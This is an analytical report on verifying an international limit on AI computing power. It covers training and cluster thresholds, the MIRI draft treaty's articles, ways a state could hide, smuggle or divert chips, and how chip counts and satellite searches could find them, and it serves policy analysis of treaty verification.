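# Verifying an international limit on AI computing power: hidden capacity, uncontrolled acquisition and escape

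## What a compute limit restricts, and the three ways to break it unseen

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, until the model fits a very large body of data. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. A compute limit caps the total FLOP in a training run, or the number of chips that anyone may hold without supervision. Several groups have proposed that states adopt such limits by treaty.

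Governments might limit AI computing power because they fear what larger models could do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the growth of AI capabilities, because they think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Governments with narrower worries, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, could also use a compute limit. A state that restrains itself alone may give its rivals an advantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may therefore refuse to limit their own AI unless they can check that others do the same.

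Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A developer can, however, calculate in advance how much arithmetic the training will take. That arithmetic also requires physical hardware. Algorithms and data can be copied over a network, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025 and must be housed somewhere with power and cooling. Few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only one that builds the most advanced lithography machines.

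Some domestic laws already impose requirements based on the total compute used in training. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and a Californian law, SB 53, imposes transparency and incident reporting above 10^26. Neither law bans training runs, whatever their size. Agreements between states go less far. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. No compute limit binds either country.

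### The training limit and the cluster limit

A treaty could set two kinds of limit. A training limit caps the total FLOP used in one training run. A cluster limit caps the size of the group of chips that anyone may hold without declaring it and accepting monitoring. The training limit is closer to what the parties care about, but outsiders can see little evidence of how many operations a past run used. Chips in a building are easier to inspect, so the cluster limit is meant to make the training limit enforceable. If every large group of chips is monitored, a developer who wants to exceed the training limit in secret can use only small groups, which are slow.

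Chips differ in speed, so a cluster limit needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the amount of hardware that matches the speed of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) collects chip specifications, by which an Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei counts as about 0.6 of an H100 and Nvidia's older A100 as about 0.3. The unit measures only speed, but memory also matters to anyone who wants to fit a large model onto a small cluster. Fifty A100s count as slightly less than 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, while 16 H100s have 1,280.

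The proposals set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list a training limit of 10^24 FLOP for the draft by Scher and colleagues, which also limits clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both prohibit training runs only above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. Miotti and colleagues also require a licence for clusters above 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 100 H100s at the chip's 16-bit rate, and prohibit those above 10^19, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Aguirre sets both cluster thresholds ten times higher, at roughly 1,000 and 100,000 H100s.

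### From chips to FLOP

One multiplication connects the two limits:

**chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds = FLOP**

The formula includes the share of capacity used because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The European Union's hardware-based method for estimating training compute multiplies the same four factors. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies the formula to a covert project, meaning an AI programme that a party runs in secret and in breach of the agreement. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 792 trillion at 40 percent use. Over a run of 740 days (63.9 million seconds), one chip contributes about 5.06 × 10^22 FLOP, so reaching 10^27 FLOP would take about 19,800 chips.

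The relation is linear, so cutting the total training compute to a tenth also cuts the number of chips to a tenth. The first column below uses Parshall's assumptions, and the others change the number format or the duration.

| Training total | 8-bit, 740 days | 16-bit, 740 days | 8-bit, 137 days | 16-bit, 137 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 19,800 chips | 39,500 | 107,000 | 214,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,980 | 3,950 | 10,700 | 21,400 |
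| 10^25 FLOP | 198 | 395 | 1,070 | 2,140 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 20 | 40 | 107 | 214 |

Rahman cites 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Parshall's assumptions, 100 H100s would pass the DeepSeek-V3 total in 740 days, and 1,000 would pass the Llama 3.1-405B total in the same time.

An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but less precisely. Under the counting rule that Scher and colleagues propose, an 8-bit operation still counts as a full operation, so a developer who uses the shorter format computes faster but can't perform more operations within the legal limit. Nvidia also advertises a rate of 3,958 trillion operations per second, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation follow a pattern of zeros that the chip can skip. Parshall leaves this rate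 out. The 16-bit columns apply to a covert project whose hardware lacks a fast 8-bit mode. Such a project would need about 65,000 Ascend 910C chips to reach 10^27 FLOP in 740 days.

Forty percent utilization is a reasonable assumption for a large training run, though some developers do better. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, gives 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP of actual training for its larger model against a theoretical peak of 7.1 × 10^23, or about 65 percent. At that rate, the run would need 12,200 chips instead of 19,800.

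Time makes the largest difference, and the choice of 740 days needs some explanation. Nothing physical stops a run at that point. Rahman takes the figure from an economic argument by the research group Epoch AI: if chips, algorithms and budgets all improve quickly, a developer who starts later with better means will overtake one who started early and is still running. The longest run worth starting is then

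**T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)**

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, of software efficiency and of investment, expressed as natural logarithms. At present these quantities multiply by about 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year, and T comes to four and a half months, or 137 days. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow the growth to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, and T rises to 740 days. The treaty's success in slowing research therefore works against its inspectors. A covert project can afford to be patient, and it needs less than a fifth of the chips. Patience has a price as well, since each additional month gives informants and inspectors another chance to discover the project. But a state that expected the halt to last for decades might accept a run of four years, which would halve the chip numbers again.

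One can also use the formula to check whether a proposal's two limits fit together. A single cluster of 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at 40 percent use, would take 914 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so in the draft by Scher and colleagues the cluster limit supports the training limit, but only narrowly. A cluster running at Miotti and colleagues' licensing threshold of 10^17 operations per second would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the total at which a training run requires a licence. In Aguirre's scheme the equivalent cluster is ten times faster and would reach that total in about 290 days, so an unlicensed cluster could complete a run that requires a licence.

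All these figures assume that the chips work as one well-connected cluster. Low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips train one model and exchange data only occasionally, allows a developer to combine several clusters that are each below the limit. This method wastes some computation, so the chip numbers in the table are a minimum for a dispersed project. In the runs that Rahman modelled, the largest single loss came from the separate copies of the model drifting apart, which left between 15 and 90 percent of the computation useful. Scher and colleagues count chips in different places as one cluster if they are networked to work together, but inspectors have to discover the connection before they can apply the rule.

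The limits would probably have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. At that pace, a cluster limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to 16 in about eight years to hold capability constant. If a treaty slowed software progress to Rahman's figure of 50 percent a year, the same reduction would take about 22 years. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips.

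### An account of hidden chips

A party that wants to exceed the training limit unseen needs chips that nobody supervises, and there are three ways to come by them. It can keep back some of the chips it already owns when the agreement begins. These are hidden capacity: chips that exist but that the party has never declared. It can obtain new ones outside the agreed channels, through smuggling or unmonitored manufacture, which is uncontrolled acquisition. Or it can withdraw declared chips from supervision, either by moving them or by concealing what they do, which is escape. The result resembles a stock account:

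**hidden compute today = chips never declared + chips acquired outside control + chips escaped − chips found or worn out**

Koopmanschap and Barten state this three-way division and credit it to Scher and colleagues, who treat locating existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use as separate tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten define success for each part: inspectors find all existing chips above the threshold and bring them into monitored facilities, all new chips above the threshold enter such facilities, and no monitored facility violates the agreement. They use "escape" for what happens inside a monitored facility, while the account above also includes chips that leave one. A chip that stays in its declared hall but does secret work counts for the hours it spends on that work.

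Because the first three terms are added together, controlling two of them perfectly does not reduce the third. Suppose a state owns one million H100-equivalents and wants to complete a secret run in 740 days, under the assumptions in the table's first column.

If inspectors control all new supply and every declared chip, but the state left 2 percent of its stock out of its declaration, it has 20,000 undeclared chips and can reach 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so it remains even if new production soon dwarfs the old stock. If the state's declared stock grew tenfold, the 20,000 hidden chips could still compute as much as before.

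Suppose the declaration was complete and no declared chip escapes, but the state secretly obtains new chips at a steady rate. Chips that arrive late contribute less, so the state needs twice as many in all. For 10^27 FLOP it must obtain about 53 chips a day. For 10^25 it needs one every two days, and for 10^24 one every 19 days.

In the third case, the inventory is complete and no one acquires undeclared chips, but the operators of declared data centres can disguise part of their work. If they divert 2 percent of the capacity of a million chips, or a little under half an hour per chip per day, they also reach 10^27 FLOP. Counting the chips would not reveal this, because every chip would still be in place.

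Wear would shrink a hidden stock of chips only slowly. Rahman notes that Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. Even if every such failure destroyed a chip for good, about 70 percent of a hidden stock would still be running after 740 days. The number of chips found depends on how well the other parties search.

The three problems affect one another. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if the parties control new supply from the first day, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start, because nothing adds to it later. They also argue that the search fails first as the limit falls. Inspectors can follow each chip from the factory to a monitored hall whatever the limit, but a lower limit means they must find smaller data centres, which look more like ordinary buildings. That seems right about the methods,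 but the tolerable error shrinks at the same pace for all three problems. For the state with a million chips, it is about 2 percent of the stock at 10^27 FLOP and 0.002 percent at 10^24. A tracking system that loses one chip in a thousand would therefore be adequate at the higher limit but useless at the lower one. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which could most affect the supply controls and inspections they consider robust.

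### Other ways to divide the task

Parshall borrows a simpler pair of terms from arms control. Completeness means the parties have accounted for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means the chips they know of do what their owners declared. Hidden capacity and uncontrolled acquisition are both failures of completeness. Escape can be a failure of either, because a chip that someone carries off makes the inventory incomplete, and one used for secret work in its proper place makes the declaration incorrect.

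Baker and colleagues start from uses of compute instead of chips. For declared uses, verifiers would confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the developer reported, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared uses, they would confirm that all the work done in known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. This approach suits agreements that regulate more than quantity, such as a rule that every large model must pass a safety test before release. It is less suited to a pure compute limit because its search for hidden chips doesn't separate new supply, which customs officers can help control, from old stock, about which they can do very little. Baker and colleagues also consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 20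 chips can reach in two years, is well below that range.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require access for inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, require rules about hardware design. The list shows negotiators which methods remain available if the other side refuses inspectors. It is less useful for finding gaps, because a government could adopt all five methods in the first group and still learn almost nothing about what runs inside a declared data centre.

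*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier study from the same institute as the draft treaty, separates verifying where chips are from verifying how they are used, and also aims to verify that model evaluations are authentic. To locate chips, it favours tracking them through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect, low-communication training lets many sites share one training run, and the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. This is persuasive for new chips, but chips sold before tracking began have to enter the system through declarations and inspections, and an owner who wants to hide some will leave them out of the declarations.

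The three-way division makes that gap easier to see. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals and found 15 kinds against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and 8 for detecting hidden capacity. They expect hidden capacity to become unmanageable first.

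## A draft treaty that would supervise any group of more than 16 chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors the hardest search of the proposals compared above, because it would require every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and published the draft in November 2025. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year and fill two standard servers. MIRI's *Summary*, a short version for general readers, compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The researchers call their numbers best guesses, which negotiators would have to revise.

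### The limits and the bodies behind them

The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people from using these models, but think it could prevent large changes to them.

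The cluster limit gives little protection against such changes. Under the paper's assumptions (8-bit numbers and 50 percent use), 16 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could retrain an existing model beyond that limit in less than three months.

A group of chips exceeds the cluster limit if it has either more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Because of the memory rule, an owner could keep only 16 of the older A100s without supervision, while a limit on speed alone would allow fifty. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same 16-chip limit but no memory rule. According to a note there, 16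 is twice the number that the book calls clearly safe.

Two bodies would run the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring, keep the registers and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately for thirty days. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so either power could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. In the companion version, a council of 15 states decides inspection requests by majority, which removes the veto but probably makes the treaty harder for a great power to accept. Under the MIRI draft, the two powers would also check each other through their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass on to them everything it learns.

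### Which articles address which problem

To address hidden capacity, Article V requires each state, within 120 days, to find every group of chips above the cluster limit, bring it into a declared facility and register the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. The state must update the register every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups may have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them over a network.

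Article VI covers uncontrolled acquisition. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared cluster, and any factory they cannot monitor would have to stop making such chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production so that no state builds up a stock and then leaves the treaty.

Article VII addresses escape by concealed use. Operators must accept continuous checks on what their chips do, and must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Article V contains the rules against physical removal. A state must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Article X, on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, applies to all three problems.

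The other articles do not deal with missing chips directly. Articles I to IV ban superintelligence, define terms, set up the governing bodies and limit training. Articles VIII and IX restrict research. Articles XI and XII cover disputes and the response to violations, which ranges from sanctions to military strikes on AI hardware. Articles XIII and XIV let the parties test new models and revise the limits. Under Article XV, a state that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

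Scher and colleagues don't expect states to adopt all this at once. They sketch a hypothetical path of six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin to track chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other every year where their data centres are, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them.
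4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the halt to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. States put the solutions into practice.

The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles a measure from the second stage.

### Finding the chips that already exist

An appendix to the draft describes how states could find their existing chips. It rates eleven methods at six cluster sizes, first for a government searching its own territory and then for foreign inspectors checking that government's work. The ratings are judgements, and no trial supports them. The table below combines the judgements on detection with the appendix's deadlines and the time each cluster needs to reach the training limit.

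| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find, according to the authors | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | easy | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | probably relatively easy | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | unclear | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | possibly quite difficult below this size | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | probably challenging | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | no judgement given | never |

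Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably locate sites of about 10,000. Consolidating chips gets harder as the permitted number shrinks. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because they thought lower limits would be increasingly infeasible.

Inspections are rated as useful for smaller groups of chips than satellites or electricity monitoring. For foreign inspectors, satellites and electricity monitoring are both rated very useful at 10,000 chips. At 1,000, satellites are rated only somewhat useful and electricity monitoring is no longer counted on. At 100, neither is counted on. Inspections keep the top rating down to 100 chips and lose it at 16.

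Four methods still have the top rating at 16 chips: mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers. That seems optimistic for a state that cheats deliberately, since its own authorities handle the reports and can falsify them. Sales records are better evidence. Manufacturers and distributors made many of these records before any treaty gave them a reason to lie, and Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government programmes bought chips through traceable channels at some point. But a sales record only shows who bought a chip, and the buyer may have moved it since. The other parties would depend heavily on informants to find a few dozen chips that a government has hidden.

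The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size needs for an illegal run. A group of 1,000 chips could finish one in 12 days, so the authorities should have it under monitoring by day 10. The schedule is much looser for groups that fall between the size thresholds. A group of 99 chips needs 118 days for a run, and its owner should report it by day 100. If the owner conceals it, the authorities have until the second year to find it, which is long enough for six illegal runs.

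This schedule also conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to register and consolidate every group of more than 16 chips. The authors offer a staged schedule as an alternative in their commentary, but concede that it might give states more opportunities to hide chips. They point out that most chips would come under supervision quickly, because relatively few facilities hold the great majority of them. But 100 overlooked chips are enough to exceed the training limit of 10^24 FLOP within four months.

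### Why the limit would have to fall

Better model designs, training methods and data keep reducing the FLOP needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly reduction, a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that averages uneven progress over past years. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of average progress. After another discovery of that size, about two chips could do the work of 16.

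The saving can also depend on the size of the run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations bring different gains in small and large training runs. An average drawn from past models may therefore not hold under a treaty that bans all large runs. The 2024 estimate covers a period when people did nearly all AI research. Companies are now automating more of it, which could make the present rate higher.

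The next table shows how fast the cluster limit would have to fall to hold capability constant. The tenfold rate is only an illustration of much faster progress. The lowest rate is what Rahman assumed for a world under a strict treaty.

| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Time until the limit must fall tenfold | Time until 16 chips must become one |
|---|---|---|
| tenfold | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| threefold (2024 estimate) | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
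| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption) | 5.7 years | 6.8 years |

At the 2024 rate of progress, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to 10,000 in about two years and to 1,000 in about four. Within those four years, inspectors would no longer be able to detect violations by satellite or electricity monitoring. A limit that starts at 16 chips would have to fall to a single H100 in two and a half years, but the appendix sets no date for registering single chips. Scher and colleagues write that if progress continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be morally undesirable anyway.

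### Restricting research, and checking the restriction

The draft treaty would instead slow the progress. Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The technical body decides which of this work to prohibit and which to permit under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains unrestricted. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors in high-risk organisations. By the paper's estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

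Much of the restricted research would fit below the cluster limit. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett traced the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But a covert team could not do all its work on so few chips, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones.

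Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms for verifying research restrictions. Eight are for finding or deterring covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for stopping the spread of algorithms, data and models that can do AI research. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to help most against covert projects. For declared organisations, Scher favours automated reviews of code and automated monitoring of what people ask AI models to do. An automated reviewer could report only violations and keep the rest of the code private, but inspectors would need proof that it had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

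One of the most useful mechanisms relies on the covert team's need for more chips. Suppose the team develops a new training method on a small hidden cluster and wants to use it in a large run. The large clusters are supervised, so inspectors review the code for each run there and look for methods that nobody has published or declared, which suggest secret research. The check fails if the team also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Verifying research therefore depends on finding hidden chips, the task it is supposed to make easier.

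Prohibition would discourage many researchers even if some violations went undetected. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would reduce the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to about 12 percent. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would take 25 years to fall to one.

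That calculation assumes research needs people. Scher expects AI systems to do much, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. A covert project would then need only chips and a capable model, so few people could inform on it. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models could not obviously advance such research much on their own, which made permitted uses easier to supervise. With today's models, inspectors would also have to check what work each model does.

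### Universities, small firms and gamers

A limit of 16 chips would affect many organisations that aren't trying to build superintelligence. A university with three eight-chip servers in one building would have to declare all 24 chips, even if three separate groups use them. Under the appendix, groups of fewer than 1,000 chips move to secured facilities, so the university would probably have to give up its server room and work remotely. A hospital that trained a model on patient records would pass 10^22 FLOP after about a week on 16 H100s, and would then have to show its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors. The draft requires logs of the inspectors' access, forbids them to take data away and allows exemptions for medical technology.

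Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but do not estimate them. They suggest that governments buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate. They add that the US government could take chips under its power of eminent domain and would owe the owners compensation.

Researchers would lose the most privacy. The measures Scher lists include monitoring software on work devices, secure offices without personal phones, and polygraph tests. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures to suppress political opponents or legitimate research.

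Scher and colleagues reply that few individuals own more than 16 H100s and that nobody would cross the limit by keeping a few old games consoles. They don't think relocating small clusters would be very burdensome, because companies already rent computers remotely. Government inspectors already work permanently in American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could abuse the treaty's powers, but argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse for freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This last argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is near.

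*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, makes a milder case for chip controls. It compares them to the rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most other people notice little. Its guess is that chip prices would rise by a few percent. But the essay defends Plan A, a different proposal for a US-China deal, partly by arguing that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. That argument doesn't apply to the MIRI draft, which restricts much smaller amounts of computing power.

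Ordinary households would fall far below the draft treaty's limit, but some other owners of gaming hardware might not. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit of 16 H100s corresponds to between 48 and 160 such computers. An internet café or design studio with 100 powerful PCs might exceed it, because chips in the same place count together even if they never run AI. Scher and colleagues deliberately avoid a sharp line between AI chips and other chips, and would monitor any group above the limit that someone could configure for AI.

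Article VI creates a larger uncertainty, because it covers every new AI chip and has no 16-chip exemption. The draft's definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors and may extend to any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, but the draft leaves the exact wording to an annex. If gaming cards met the definition, then read literally, Article VI would require every new card to go to a declared data centre. The drafters evidently don't intend this, since in their commentary they ask states only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. They also note that current AI chips are distinguished by large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Gaming cards generally lack this memory, so an annex that used it to define AI chips would protect gamers.

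The treaty's protection for home computers might not last. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of computing power falls by 30 percent a year. At that rate, hardware equal to 16 H100s would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten, which some hobbyists could afford. The ban on research into better chips should slow the fall in price, and the ban on better algorithms should reduce the pressure to lower the limit. If these controls on AI researchers failed, the parties would have to monitor home computers or accept that the limit no longer worked, so owners of home computers have an interest in keeping the controls strict.

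## Counting the world's AI chips and finding large data centres

A search for hidden chips can start with a count of how many exist. If investigators know roughly how many AI chips manufacturers have sold and who owns most of them, nobody can be hiding more than the number left over. Koopmanschap and Barten used this approach in July 2026, when they estimated that the world had 20.2 million AI chips and linked 15.7 million of them to an owning company. They expect investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

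### Where the count comes from

Both totals are estimates from public sources, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains how the research group makes them. The group first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, using financial reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage. It then divides the sales among the buyers, using what Nvidia and other sellers disclose about their customers and press reports of large purchases. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible values, and publishes the middle result with a range around it. Nobody has matched serial numbers to buildings, so a "traced" chip is one that a named company probably owns.

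Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as chips, but *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, gives the same figure as the total in H100-equivalents at the end of March. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million missing H100-equivalents could be about 430,000 TPUv7s or more than three million of Nvidia's older A100s. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers where it can, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit numbers, so the two definitions can give different totals for the same hardware.

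The ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, starting in 2022, or in 2023 for Google. They exclude older chips and those that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share of this computing power owned by five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An inspectorate with access to these companies' asset records could therefore use them to check most of the world's AI compute.

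The owners of most of the 4.5 million chips outside the named companies are roughly known. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the chips to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. The other owners include smaller cloud companies, state-backed computing projects, research laboratories, firms that prefer to own their hardware, and probably the first buyers of chips that smugglers later took to China. The largest of the smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts (MW) of active data centres. If its chips each need as much power as those at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where 200,000 chips drew about 300 MW in March 2025, CoreWeave alone owns around 570,000 H100-equivalents, or a sixth of the 3.36 million. This supports the expectation that investigators could trace many more chips, but the final figure of about a million is still a judgement, because Koopmanschap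 and Barten do not calculate it.

Some chips would be hard to locate even if every owner were honest. Sellers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. With a one-month delay between sale and installation, an inspectorate that counted only installed chips would miss about 670,000 H100-equivalents from this supplier alone.

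### A second count, from customs records

A separate Epoch AI estimate, published in October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data to work out where chips ended up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself.

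One dataset counts chips by owner and the other by importing country. American companies own data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can own or rent chips outside China, so chips are not always in their owner's country. The ownership data assign China 1.12 million H100-equivalents, or 5.5 percent of the total, while the import data give it about 10 percent. On a stock of 20.2 million, the difference would be about 900,000, nearly as many as the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. Part of the difference may come from the different periods the datasets cover. A treaty inspectorate could investigate such a gap by asking which companies own the chips in the customs records. But those records cover only goods that importers declared, and they do not track chips after import.

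### Why the remainder limits a hidden cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough upper bound of about a million chips for a hidden cluster, which assumes that one secret owner collected every unaccounted chip and installed them all at one site. This bound is weak because a million H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization would reach 10^27 FLOP in 15 days.

The bound also assumes that every known owner reports its chips honestly. If a company kept some of its traced chips in an undeclared building, perhaps because its government asked it to, the ownership count would stay the same.

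Small errors in the totals also matter, because the million unaccounted chips are the difference between two much larger estimates. If Epoch AI's total were 5 percent too low, the number of unaccounted chips would double. The next table shows how accurate a count would have to be to rule out a single hidden cluster at each limit.

| Cluster limit, in H100-equivalents | Clusters of that size that a million chips could fill | Share of 20.2 million chips that inspectors must account for |
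|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99.9995% |
| 16 | 62,500 | 99.99992% |

Honest companies with good accounts might keep records accurate enough for the first row. The last row would require records that cover every owner in the world and miss fewer than one chip in a million.

The stock is also growing fast. By Epoch AI's figures, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a stock of 20.2 million at the end of March 2026 would have grown to nearly 39 million by early December. If the unaccounted share stayed at 5 percent, it would have grown from one million to almost two million. Starting to count early would therefore help a treaty, even before the parties agreed on a limit.

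### How researchers find a data centre

Ownership records do not show where chips are, so inspectors also need to find the buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers do this without access to any site. They usually begin with a lead from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an existing database. For example, after *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. Sometimes they find other sites during a search, as when they were looking for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, and came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

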